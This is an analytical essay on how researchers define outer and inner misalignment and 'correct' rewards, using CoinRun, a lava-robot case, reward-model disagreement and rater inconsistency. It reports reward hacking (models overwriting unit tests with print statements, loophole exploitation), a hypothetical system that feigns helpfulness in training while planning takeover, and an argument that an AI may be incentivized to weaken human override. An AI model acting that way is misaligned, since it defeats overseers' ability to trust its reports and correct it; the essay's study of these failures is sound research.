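Ngo returned to the subject in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) with several definitions, each meant to improve on the one before. The simplest applies to a policy that earns high reward in training and is then placed in a new environment without retraining. If the policy competently does something undesirable there, the failure is outer if the original reward function gives that behavior a high reward, and inner if it gives a low one. Langosco and colleagues used the same test to distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization.

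Ngo points out that this makes sense when the two environments are similar, as when a program trained to play Go against an AI plays a human instead. But the failures that worry him most involve large shifts, such as from simulation to the real world or from one task to another. There may then be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward function to the new environment, even for human evaluators, and the choice among them can determine whether the failure counts as outer or inner.

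Ngo's refinement classifies misbehaviour in the test environment by its cause. No training takes place there, so the reward's value there had no influence on the policy. The training rewards and the inductive biases of the network and algorithm did influence it. A failure is outer if incorrect training rewards were the main cause and inner if inductive biases were. Because both contribute to every action, Ngo suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If a few easily corrected data points had a large effect, the failure is clearly outer.

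In CoinRun, no such correction was available, because no change to the rewards on the original levels could have favoured the coin over the end of the level. CoinRun is therefore an inner failure by this test, and that classification doesn't depend on what the reward function gives when the coin is somewhere else.

One difficulty with the measure is that it depends on what developers can reward. Current rewards depend on behaviour, but under some speculative proposals developers would also reward or penalize a network's internal activations. Ngo notes that if these proposals work, many failures now classed as inner will become outer. He considers this an advantage, since a failure that developers can trace to a reward is easier to fix. In systems that continue to learn during deployment, new states become visited states as the system meets them. Ngo classes a failure in such a system as outer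 if better rewards could have changed the policy's goals in time to prevent a catastrophe.

Steven Byrnes uses a simpler test that also relies only on rewards given in training. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he defines outer misalignment as giving positive rewards for behaviour "immediately contrary" to what the programmer wanted, or negative rewards for behaviour the programmer wanted. His examples include the boat race and a reward function that gives points whenever an agent's code passes unit tests, which are small automatic checks. If the agent did the right thing for the wrong reasons and the reward function rewarded it, Byrnes calls the problem inner misalignment.

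Byrnes restricts this division to rewards that depend only on outward behaviour. If a reward could also depend on the agent's thoughts, developers could penalize bad reasons directly, and the distinction would serve no purpose. He thinks a behaviour-based reward captures the designer's intention as well as it can if it is never given for bad behaviour. The agent may still acquire the wrong motivation, and a different training environment might help, but he expects that sometimes rewarding unwanted behaviour would only make things worse.

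In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner objects to the whole approach of seeking a reward that represents what the designer wants. According to a 2023 summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), he is criticizing a strategy in which developers capture what they want in a loss function, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argues that each of these steps either creates a serious but avoidable difficulty or rests on an unnecessary assumption.

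One of his reasons is that shaping, or rewarding steps towards a goal, helps train both animals and AI. A developer who thinks of reward only as an encoding of the goal may overlook this. Shaping is a problem for Byrnes's view because it rewards an agent that has not yet done what the designer wants, and it can still improve what the agent learns. It is less of a problem for definitions based on which policies are optimal, since potential-based shaping leaves those policies unchanged.

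Turner would also stop using the label "outer alignment failure". In his experience, people who use it always have to explain that they mean training rewarded the wrong thing. He would rather say that R rewarded bad behaviour in situations A, B and C. Anyone with the training records can check this if they also know what the designer wanted in each situation. For inner failures, Turner would say that training reinforced undesired thinking when the agent did something superficially good. This is harder to check because training records don't usually show why an agent acted as it did.

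### Two senses in one paper

Shah and colleagues use two of these senses in the same paper. In the introduction, they describe goal misgeneralization as pursuing an unintended goal despite "correct feedback during training". In their running example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it is often paired with a bot that visits them in the correct order. In the test, the researchers pair it with a bot that uses a wrong order, and it follows this bot too, despite repeated penalties. Shah and colleagues say that there was no reward misspecification, and they base this only on what happened in training, where the agent was only ever rewarded for visiting the spheres in the correct order.

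Later in the paper, they adopt a distinction between three objectives from a 2018 article by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team:

- The ideal objective is the hypothetical one that describes the good behaviour the designers have in mind.
- The design objective is the one they actually use to build the system.
- The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does.

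Outer misalignment, or specification gaming, is a gap between the ideal and design objectives. Inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization, is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. Both definitions compare whole objectives, without limiting the comparison to states visited in training.

Both accounts lead to the same classification of the sphere example, because the reward program covers every order in which the agent might visit the spheres and gave negative rewards in the test. The classifications would differ if the developers of CoinRun had used the program that rewards reaching the end of the level, which would have produced the same agent. All its feedback on the training levels would have been correct, so by the introduction's standard, the agent that later ran past the coin would have misgeneralized its goal. But the design objective would have differed from the ideal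 one, so under the other account the same failure would be outer misalignment.

The paper's formal definition adds to the difficulty because it takes the scoring function used in training to define the intended goal. It counts goal misgeneralization only when the model's behaviour in the test is inconsistent with that goal. An agent trained on the end-of-level program and tested with a moved coin does what its scoring function rewards, so by this definition it has not misgeneralized.

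### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use different senses of "correct". When Bengio and colleagues call the CoinRun goal correctly specified, they are judging the rule itself, including how it applies to levels not used in training. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper evaluates the feedback, which is closer to visited-state correctness. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* uses preference orderings, so whether a reward counts as correct depends on which outcomes one chooses to order.

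"Correctly specified" can also describe an agent's goal rather than a training reward. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that under certain conditions even an AI system with a "correctly specified" goal of human welfare would have an incentive to weaken people's power to override it. The goal is correct here because of its content, regardless of what feedback produced it. Taking the phrase to mean correct feedback would misread the argument, because a system trained on correct feedback can still end up with a different goal.

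### CoinRun under each view

The table applies these views to the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin after it was moved. The third column covers the actual reward program, which rewarded the agent for getting the coin. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which developers used the end-of-level program and got the same agent. The 2020 definitions predate the experiment, so their rows show only what the definitions imply about it.

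| View | What decides the verdict | Coin program | End-of-level program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, original definition | whether any policy can do well in training and badly in deployment | outer failure | outer failure |
| Hubinger, 2020 comments | policies that are optimal for the reward in deployment | inner failure, in the broad sense | outer failure |
| Shah, 2020 comment | behaviour that the reward favours on the training distribution | inner failure | inner failure |
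| Commenter who asks for one aligned optimal model | whether the reward is right in deployment | inner failure | outer failure |
| Ngo, 2020 comments | how the reward, or a natural generalization, would score the behaviour | inner failure if the agent is a mesa-optimizer, otherwise a robustness failure | outer failure |
| Ngo, reward in the new environment | the agent's score on the test levels | inner failure | outer failure |
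| Ngo, cause of the failure | training rewards and inductive biases | inner failure | inner failure |
| Byrnes | whether training rewarded bad outward behaviour | inner failure | inner failure |
| Turner | which actions training rewarded | no label; training rewarded no bad action | no label; training rewarded no bad action |
| Shah and colleagues, correct feedback | feedback given in training | goal misgeneralization | goal misgeneralization |
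| Shah and colleagues, three objectives | the whole design objective against the ideal one | inner misalignment | outer misalignment |

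## Does agreement on visited states make every reward correct?

Visited-state correctness requires a reward to be right only on the states where training computed it. This does not make every reward correct, because a reward with a wrong value on even one of those states fails. The objection that the definition is trivial is therefore false if it means that every reward passes. A weaker version of the objection is true, since the definition does not constrain the reward's values on any other state.

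### A reward that failed

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a recent failure of this kind. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's language models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

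OpenAI trained its models for the Nerdy personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. Its staff used the company's coding agent to compare outputs from the training run that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. The reward was therefore wrong on visited states, because it favored something the designers had not meant to encourage in outputs the model produced during training. OpenAI later removed the reward.

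OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but as goblin mentions rose under that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks the habit transferred from one setting to the other, and that reusing the models' outputs as training data reinforced it. Correctness on visited states covers the wrong scores on Nerdy outputs but not the spread to other prompts, which depended on how the model generalized and what data OpenAI reused.

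### How many rewards pass

Suppose a small world has m visited states and n unvisited ones, and a reward can take any of k values in each state. There are k^(m+n) possible reward functions. One that agrees with R\* on the visited states has no freedom there and complete freedom elsewhere, so k^n of them pass. As a share of the total, that is

$$\frac{k^n}{k^{m+n}} = k^{-m}$$

With 20 visited states, 30 unvisited states and two possible values, only about one reward function in a million agrees with the correct values on every visited state, but that is still just over a billion functions. If rewards can be any real number, infinitely many agree as soon as a single state is unvisited. Correctness on visited states is therefore a demanding test, but many rewards pass it, so it gives no reason to speak of *the* correct reward.

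The rewards in this class, which includes R\*, all have the same effect on training, as the two CoinRun programs do. If the developers could have written R\* down and repeated the run with it, using the same random seeds, the algorithm would have received the same number at every step, visited the same states and produced the same policy. So a reward with visited-state correctness produces the same policy that the intended reward would have produced in that run.

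### A reward of 100 for lava

Candidate C in the earlier lava table is Rohin Shah's awkward case from the 2020 exchange. It assigns +100 to lava, yet it counts as correct because training contained no lava.

Lava can end up with a strange reward even when the designer isn't reckless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce the example with a story about an engineer who trains a perception system to recognize grass and dirt, then defines the reward using its output. When the robot meets lava, the perception system returns a meaningless classification, so the reward for lava could be anything. In another of their test maps, two sensors that agreed during training disagree about some cells. A robot whose reward relies on only one of the sensors drives to those cells instead of the target that both sensors recognize.

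Shah was worried about two definitions that Hubinger had proposed. A reward is outer aligned if it incentivizes good behaviour given unlimited data, and a model is inner aligned if it behaves well according to that reward. If "unlimited data" meant only training data, the +100 reward would be outer aligned, because training has no lava. A robot that drives into lava would be inner aligned, because the reward gives it 100 points for doing so. Both definitions would therefore be met even though the robot destroys itself.

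Hubinger avoids this result by including deployment data. Shah avoids it by asking whether the learned policy behaves well in deployment by the designer's standards, which the robot clearly doesn't. The lava case is therefore a decisive objection to any scheme that checks a reward only on visited states and then uses the same reward to judge the policy everywhere. It is a much weaker objection to schemes that judge the policy directly against the designer's intent.

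### Faults that first appear in deployment

Under visited-state correctness, a fault that first appears in deployment can never be blamed on the reward. This is a reasonable account of the cause if the policy stops learning when training ends, because, as *Outer vs inner misalignment* points out, the reward's value for lava had no part in producing the policy.

Calling every reward that agrees on the visited states correct is a poor account when a system continues to use the reward after training. The robot in the experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plans a new route on each map by maximizing the reward it was given. If that reward has no penalty for lava, the robot drives through it. The missing penalty causes the damage, even though the reward was right on every map the designer had tried.

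Similarly, when developers reuse a reward model to train a second system, or when a system keeps learning in use, a value that had no effect in the original run can start to have one. For such systems, the visited states would have to include every state on which anyone computes the reward, during or after training. Otherwise, a reward could pass the test while doing harm.

### Loopholes that training has not found

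The set of visited states, V, depends on the policy and grows during training, so a reward with a loophole counts as correct until the agent finds the loophole. Because training never removes states from V, an incorrect reward stays incorrect unless the developers change it.

The fork from the first section shows that whether a reward is right on every visited state can depend on luck. Suppose again that room B, on the left, should be worth 0 but the training reward gives 100 there. With the same step size as before, each rewarded right turn raises the probability of the next, from 50% to about 62%, then 71%, then 76%. Multiplying the probabilities over ten episodes shows that about 7% of runs never enter room B. The reward has been right at every step in those runs and wrong at least once in the other 93%, although all the runs used the same reward function.

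If training continues, the share of runs that have avoided room B falls towards zero. The first time the agent turns left, the return of 100 lowers the parameter θ by at least 50, and the agent then turns left almost every time. The error starts to count against the reward in the same episode that it starts to affect the policy.

Experiments with language models also show that the timing of reward hacking varies. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs that trained models on programming problems, with loopholes that let them earn reward without solving anything. For each run, they recorded the onset of reward hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited a loophole. The onset differed between repeated runs with identical settings, and it changed with the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of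 the problems. Models that cheated more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner.

Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that predicts the onset of cheating from a few smaller runs. They used it to choose a better order for the same problems, and models trained in that order went 96.6% longer before cheating became dominant. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made the cheating worse, and more attempts per problem made it start earlier.

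The onset is closer to the averaged measures of correctness, in which an error counts more the more often the agent encounters it. In the strict sense, a single rewarded exploit makes the reward incorrect, which may happen much earlier than the onset. Developers can make a reward look better on an averaged measure for a while by reordering the problems, without removing any loophole.

An agent can also come close to exploiting a loophole without benefiting from it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small language models write access to the code that tested their solutions. Early in training the models often rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts earned little reward because the new tests contained checks that the models' own solutions failed. The models went back to trying to solve the problems. After about 25 training steps, they began replacing the tests with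 print statements that could not fail, and this soon became their main strategy. One of the two models kept solving easier problems honestly.

A reviewer who examined the records before the successful rewrites became dominant would have seen many tampering attempts, mostly with low rewards, and could reasonably have concluded that the reward dealt with tampering well enough. Whether this was true depended partly on how hard the problems were, because honest work earned higher rewards on easy ones.

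### Rewards that designers revise until training looks right

Designers seldom keep their first reward function. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight publications whose authors described their process. These researchers adjusted the reward until the algorithm learned a policy they were satisfied with.

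Language models now do some of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that propose a reward, train a policy on it, evaluate the behaviour and revise the reward. In one run of a method called Eureka, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot that had to press a button. The resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best reward and prompted the language model to improve it.

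Designers discard the rewards that fail in training, so we should expect the one they keep to look right there. This selection can only remove faults that show up in training. Suppose half of the candidate rewards for the lava-free maps give +100 for lava but are otherwise as good as the rest. About half of the rewards that survive testing will then also give +100 for lava.

Selection doesn't even guarantee that a reward is right on the visited states, because designers select for what they can see or measure. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small study in which two of its authors rated the behaviour of simulated humanoids meant to walk or crawl. The benchmark scored the humanoids with its own reward function. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference score, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two handwritten policies, one that hopped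 backwards and one that rocked in place, reached comparable scores.

In a simulated care task, a policy that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to judge from a video, so a designer could watch this policy and approve it. The error would be on a visited state, so in principle someone could have found it.

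Booth and colleagues found further errors that had little to do with unvisited states. They asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for a small grid world. The agent had to spend as much time as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Although a reward function consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose optimal policies differed significantly from what they wanted. The experts tended to score how good each state and action was, whereas the algorithm maximizes the total reward over the whole episode.

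A designer can miss such a fault if the trained agent is not optimal, and more training or another algorithm may then expose it. In the same study, 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward to their chosen algorithm or settings, meaning it worked well with those choices but less well than some alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

### The all-zero reward

The triviality charge is fully justified if correctness requires only that at least one optimal policy be an intended one. A reward of zero in every state makes every policy optimal, so it counts as correct for any task and any set of states.

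The problem also arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. The all-zero reward is always one of them. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions "just silly", because a useful reward should distinguish desired policies from undesired ones. To address this, Ng and Russell chose a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones.

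Separation is not always possible. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that in some environments only the zero reward makes the observed policy optimal. Observation can't rule out the zero reward either, since according to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), no single experiment can establish that an agent's reward is not constant. An agent whose reward is constant does equally well whatever it does, so it may act exactly as if it had a goal.

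The zero reward is the simplest example of what *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a trivial reward function, meaning one that gives every policy the same expected return. For the robot that always makes ten moves, a reward of 1 per move is trivial, because every plan earns 10. If the robot could end the episode early, this reward would not be trivial, because longer episodes would earn more. A potential-based shaping term is also trivial on its own in an endless task with discounting and bounded potentials, because its discounted total depends only on the starting state.

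The all-zero reward is useless for training. Under REINFORCE, a return that is always zero never changes the parameters, so the agent keeps its initial policy.

One commenter in the 2020 exchange asked only that at least one optimal model be aligned. On its own, that standard would accept the all-zero reward for any maze, or for any other task in which aligned behaviour is possible. Requiring every optimal policy to be intended rules out the all-zero reward and other trivial rewards, unless all possible behaviour is acceptable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, knowing all the optimal policies determines the reward up to changes that preserve those policies.

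The stricter requirement still depends on where the policies have to behave as intended. On CoinRun's original training levels, every policy with the highest possible return reaches the coin, so the coin program and the program that rewards reaching the end of the level both pass. If these policies also had to collect the coin wherever it might be, both programs would fail, because a policy that always runs to the end of the level is optimal on the training levels but can miss a coin placed elsewhere. This broader requirement is close to Wentworth's original definition, which hardly any training run could satisfy.

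A workable version requires that every policy that is optimal in the training environment does what the designer wants there. The all-zero reward fails this test, so the test is no longer trivial. But both CoinRun programs pass, so it still does not single out one reward function.

### What the weak sense is useful for

Shah's claim that the weaker sense is easier to check has some support. OpenAI did this kind of check when it audited the Nerdy reward, and it found the fault.

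OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November, after the launch of GPT-5.1, but it connected the goblins to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4. By the time it found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. One difficulty was that a single goblin "could be harmless, even charming". The designers objected to the frequency, which nobody can see in one output. A reviewer who judged the outputs one at a time would probably have approved many of them.

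The number of states is another practical difficulty. Deng and colleagues collected runs containing more than 19.3 million attempts, or about 59,000 per run. They used automatic detectors to find the cheating, which is feasible when researchers know what the loopholes are. Human judgement is also imperfect. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 for whether a policy had completed its task, but only 0.54 for whether it had done so naturally. In practice, developers can use samples and detectors to estimate whether a reward is correct on visited states, but they can seldom establish that it is correct on all of them.

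The weak sense is most useful for deciding whether the training feedback needs fixing. Correcting reward errors on visited states changes what the agent learns from. If the reward was right on all of those states, R\* would have produced the same policy, so rewriting the reward for other states has no effect unless training will reach them. In CoinRun, moving the coin in some of the training levels helped. Shaping is another option, since it changes the rewards on visited states.

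A further defence is that a definition of correct feedback need not predict what happens in deployment, because other tests can do that. This is reasonable for a claim about a finished run, but less convincing when developers plan to reuse the reward. A longer run, a more capable model or a different random seed can change which states are visited, and the earlier result does not carry over to the new ones. The repeated runs of Deng and colleagues show that this can happen even with identical settings.

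Visited-state correctness is therefore better understood as a property of the feedback given in a particular run than of the reward function. Shah and colleagues write about "correct feedback", a claim the training record can support. Calling the reward function itself correct on the same evidence is misleading. In the fork example, every run that never entered room B received correct feedback, even though the reward function would have given 100 points for entering the wrong room.

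## Does a reward have a value on a state where it was never computed?

All-state correctness and deployment correctness both compare R(s) with R\*(s) on states that training may never have reached. The comparison makes sense only if both rewards have values there. The fork example stipulated a reward for room B, but whether a real training reward has a value on such a state depends on whether it comes from a program, a reward model or a person.

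### Programs

A program's value on a new state is the number it would return if someone ran it there. Langosco and colleagues ran the coin program on levels where the coin had been moved, but the program already had a value on those levels before they ran it.

The number can be arbitrary, though. If the table held two red blocks, the program that rewarded the height of a red block's bottom face might use whichever block the simulator listed first, and reordering the list could change the reward. The designers never chose that number, but it is still the program's value, and anyone who knows what the designers wanted can call it wrong. If the table held no red block, the program might stop with an error. It would then have no value in that state, and it could have all-state correctness only if S excluded such states.

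The value is less clear when the agent can change the program that computes its reward. The language models that Wu and Tang trained could overwrite the tests that scored their solutions. Suppose a model submits a wrong solution and replaces the tests with a print statement. The original tests would give the solution a low reward, but the replacement gives it a high one. "The reward in this state" could mean either number. *Outer vs inner misalignment* puts this kind of tampering in a third category because neither "outer" nor "inner" seems quite right for it.

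### Reward models

A trained reward model also returns a number for any text, even text very unlike the examples people judged. Even during training, it scores many responses that no person has rated. Those responses count as visited because training computed the reward on them, but their scores come from the reward model's generalization.

The human judgements do not fully determine those scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that were trained on the same comparisons and used the same underlying language model. They differed only in a small final layer, yet they gave substantially different scores to identical responses. The measured differences could not all be explained by constant offsets, which would have been harmless because adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

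The disagreement grows on unfamiliar material. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data and diverged on other data. They diverged most when their underlying language models came from separate pretraining runs. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.)

The choice of underlying model can also shift a reward model's scores in a predictable direction. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations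 of "Freedom" highest.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed early in training, then levelled off before closing. With a second dataset, substantially reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. These experiments measured only how the models ranked words about achievement and words about relationships, so they don't show how much data other values would need. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a smaller effect of the same kind, in which reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever preference data they learned from.

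A developer can ask whether a particular reward model is right about a new prompt. But the raters' comparisons don't define a single reward for that prompt, because several reward models fit the comparisons about equally well and score the prompt differently. Retraining the reward model from another starting point changes the reward function, even if the raters and their judgements stay the same.

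### Human raters

When the reward is a live human rating, a state has no rating until somebody rates it. One could instead use the rating the person would have given, but this can depend on when and how someone asks, and on what the person knows.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, for raters who had scored the same or nearly the same thing more than once. They found 683 such pairs of ratings, and in 136 of them (about 20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that this answer can look balanced or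 evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind.

They examined 44 cases in which the prompt, response and chatbot were identical. They classed 25 of these as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference and answered because the task required it. Another 14 were "constructed preferences", which people put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. The researchers had selected these cases because the scores disagreed, so the proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are among ratings overall.

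The wording of a request can also change how people rate it. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. In an extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts.

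The evaluator who thought the simulated robot hand was grasping the object would presumably have given a different rating after seeing it from a second camera. So the question of what the evaluator would have said about a state has at least two answers, one for each set of camera views.

Developers can remove much of this uncertainty by specifying a procedure, such as defining R(s) as the average rating that a certain pool of people would give with fixed instructions, interface and information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept something similar for weak preferences. They say that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a measurable preference and training on it can be defensible. They don't accept it when there is no preference behind the variation, or when the variation depends on wording or order. In those cases the average still exists, but they question whether it is worth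 using as a reward. For example, the three ratings of the "Hello" exchange have a definite average of about 53, even if we can learn little from it about what the rater wants.

### A quiz about pull requests

Rohin Shah devised a short quiz that shows how much can depend on a rater who was never asked for a judgment. An AI system writes pull requests. Human programmers merge each one they judge useful, and the system receives a reward for every merge. Throughout training, the programmers judge correctly. In deployment, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements. Shah asks whether this is outer or inner misalignment.

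If the reward is whether a programmer judges that the pull request implements the feature well, the useless pull requests get a low reward, so the reward is correct for them and the failure is inner. If the reward is whether a human merges the pull request, the useless ones get a high reward, and the failure is outer. Both descriptions fit the training process equally well, because in training the programmers merged exactly the pull requests that were useful. All the feedback was correct, so the reward has visited-state correctness on either description, but it has deployment correctness only on the first.

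In the original story of this kind, from the paper by Shah and colleagues, the system wants people to click "merge", so it steals billions of dollars to bribe them. That case is slightly easier to classify because the training reward came from a reward model fitted to programmers' comparisons, and anyone could give that model a useless pull request and read off the score. In the quiz, the merges themselves produce the reward, so there is no separate reward model to query.

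The quiz's second scenario is the same, except that the system had noticed it was in training. It wrote useful pull requests to trick people into thinking it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms. Shah put both scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. A majority called the first one outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second one inner misalignment.

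These answers are hard to reconcile because the second scenario only adds information to the first. If the added detail makes the failure clearly inner, the failure should be either inner or ambiguous without it. Shah suggests several explanations. People may say "outer" when a story is about the training process and "inner" when it describes the system's reasoning, or they may classify a failure as inner because it involves deception. They may also have assumed that the first scenario left out nothing important, in which case the system was not deceiving anyone. One reader defended the answers by arguing that the first scenario is ambiguous but much more likely to be an outer failure. The survey was small and informal, and respondents quickly changed their minds after discussion, so it is better evidence of unclear terms than of settled disagreement.

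Another reader thought the reward in both scenarios was ill-defined. It could be the judgement that programmers reach under normal working conditions, the only conditions in which training sampled it. Or it could be the physical process in which people respond to what the system does and click a button. Under the second description, forcing someone to click is another way of producing the reward. The reader preferred this description, and so regarded both scenarios mainly as failures to specify the reward.

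If we judge only the feedback that training actually gave, we avoid the question about the farms, and both scenarios are inner failures, as they are on Byrnes's test. But if good feedback must also withhold reward from good work done for bad reasons, the second scenario becomes an outer failure and the first is unclear. Shah points out that this approach still needs some hypothetical rewards. To know whether the feedback favoured good work, one may have to know what a programmer would have done if the system had left out a requested feature to avoid a security hole. The system met that situation in training but never took that action.

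### What InstructGPT's labellers would have preferred

InstructGPT gave advice on stealing from a grocery store. Whether it misgeneralized its goal in doing so depends on a hypothetical reward of this kind, that is, on whether the people who labelled its training data would have preferred a polite refusal.

When Shah and colleagues asked, one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for such answers had probably been quite noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues therefore leave the diagnosis open.

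If the labellers were split, the diagnosis could depend on a small difference in how many would have preferred a refusal. Suppose 55% would have. A reward that follows the majority then favours refusing, and the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. If only 45% would have, that reward favours the harmful advice, and the failure counts as specification gaming, even though the model and its answer are the same. The percentage could change with the wording of the instructions, and the reversals in PluriHarms show that the choice of labellers can decide close cases.

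Asking the labellers today would not completely settle the matter, because it would show what they prefer now, after years of public discussion about how chatbots should handle such requests. To recover the reward from the original training, someone would have to reconstruct the labellers' instructions and state of mind at the time.

### Whether an uncomputed value can matter

One respondent to Shah's quiz argued that he had identified the wrong problem. Developers often know what reward they would have given, the respondent said, because they can query the program, the reward model or the labellers. But that reward had no causal influence on the trained system, so the respondent thought it silly to classify the system's failures by it. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to doubt such classifications.

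The objection is sound as an account of why a policy behaves as it does, as the fork example showed. Some textbook algorithms make this easy to doubt because they use the reward everywhere. *Reward is not the optimization target* contrasts real learning with value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If drugs on the other side of the world had a very high reward, value iteration would pass that value back until the best policy was to travel there and take them. That reward would have no effect on a real learner that had never tried the drugs. Value iteration differs because it computes the reward on every state, so every state counts as visited.

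The objection is much weaker as a reason to ignore the values altogether, because people and systems keep using a reward after the first training run, for example in retraining. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun failure by adding levels with a randomly placed coin. This worked because the coin program gave the right rewards on those levels. The end-of-level program is interchangeable with it in the original run, but on the new levels it would have reinforced the failure by rewarding the agent for running past the coin.

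How much retraining can achieve also depends on the policy. *Outer vs inner misalignment* describes two possibilities for systems that keep learning in deployment. Their goals may change easily in response to new rewards, and then the reward's values on new states can correct them quickly. Or their goals may be hard to change, perhaps because a penalized system learns only that people will catch a certain kind of misbehaviour. Good values on new states would then help much less, and not at all if the system can cause a catastrophe within a few steps.

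Another use is monitoring, which Shah and colleagues recommend for detecting goal misgeneralization in deployment before it becomes catastrophic. In the pull-request story, a monitor that counted merges would show excellent performance while the farms were running, but one that checked whether the features worked would show a serious problem. The choice between these two descriptions of the reward made no difference in training, but in deployment it determines whether the monitor detects the problem.

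Finally, some systems compute the reward while they are in use, such as the planning robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Another example is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The language model's parameters stay the same, but the reward determines which answer the user sees. In *Helping or Herding?*, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. In such a system, a reward value that nobody has yet computed can directly cause a failure as soon as the system computes it.

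### Extending a reward to unfamiliar situations

Ngo's point that a large shift leaves many reasonable ways to extend a reward applies even when everyone agrees on what happened in training. Suppose the pull-request system moves to a codebase that only other AI systems read and maintain. Its old reward for useful pull requests could now be extended to favor code that human programmers would approve of, code that runs well, or code that the other systems can work with. All three are reasonable readings of "useful", and they may have coincided for every pull request in training.

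Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein raises a more general version of this problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out in detail. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All your past sums fit both rules, so the sceptic asks which fact about you makes 125 the right answer. The sceptic allows you perfect memory and full knowledge of your own mind and behaviour, so you have to name a fact that settles the matter rather than find more evidence. Similarly, both CoinRun programs fit every reward on the original levels.

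A natural answer is that you meant addition because you would have said 125. This is the same move as defining a reward by what raters would have said, and it meets three difficulties that also arise for rewards:

- Some numbers are too large for anyone to add, just as some pull requests are too long for anyone to review. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass can be disposed to break on a distant star that it will never reach. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could stay as it is, whereas a person would need an impossibly large brain. Similarly, a programmer with unlimited time and ability is unlike any actual rater.
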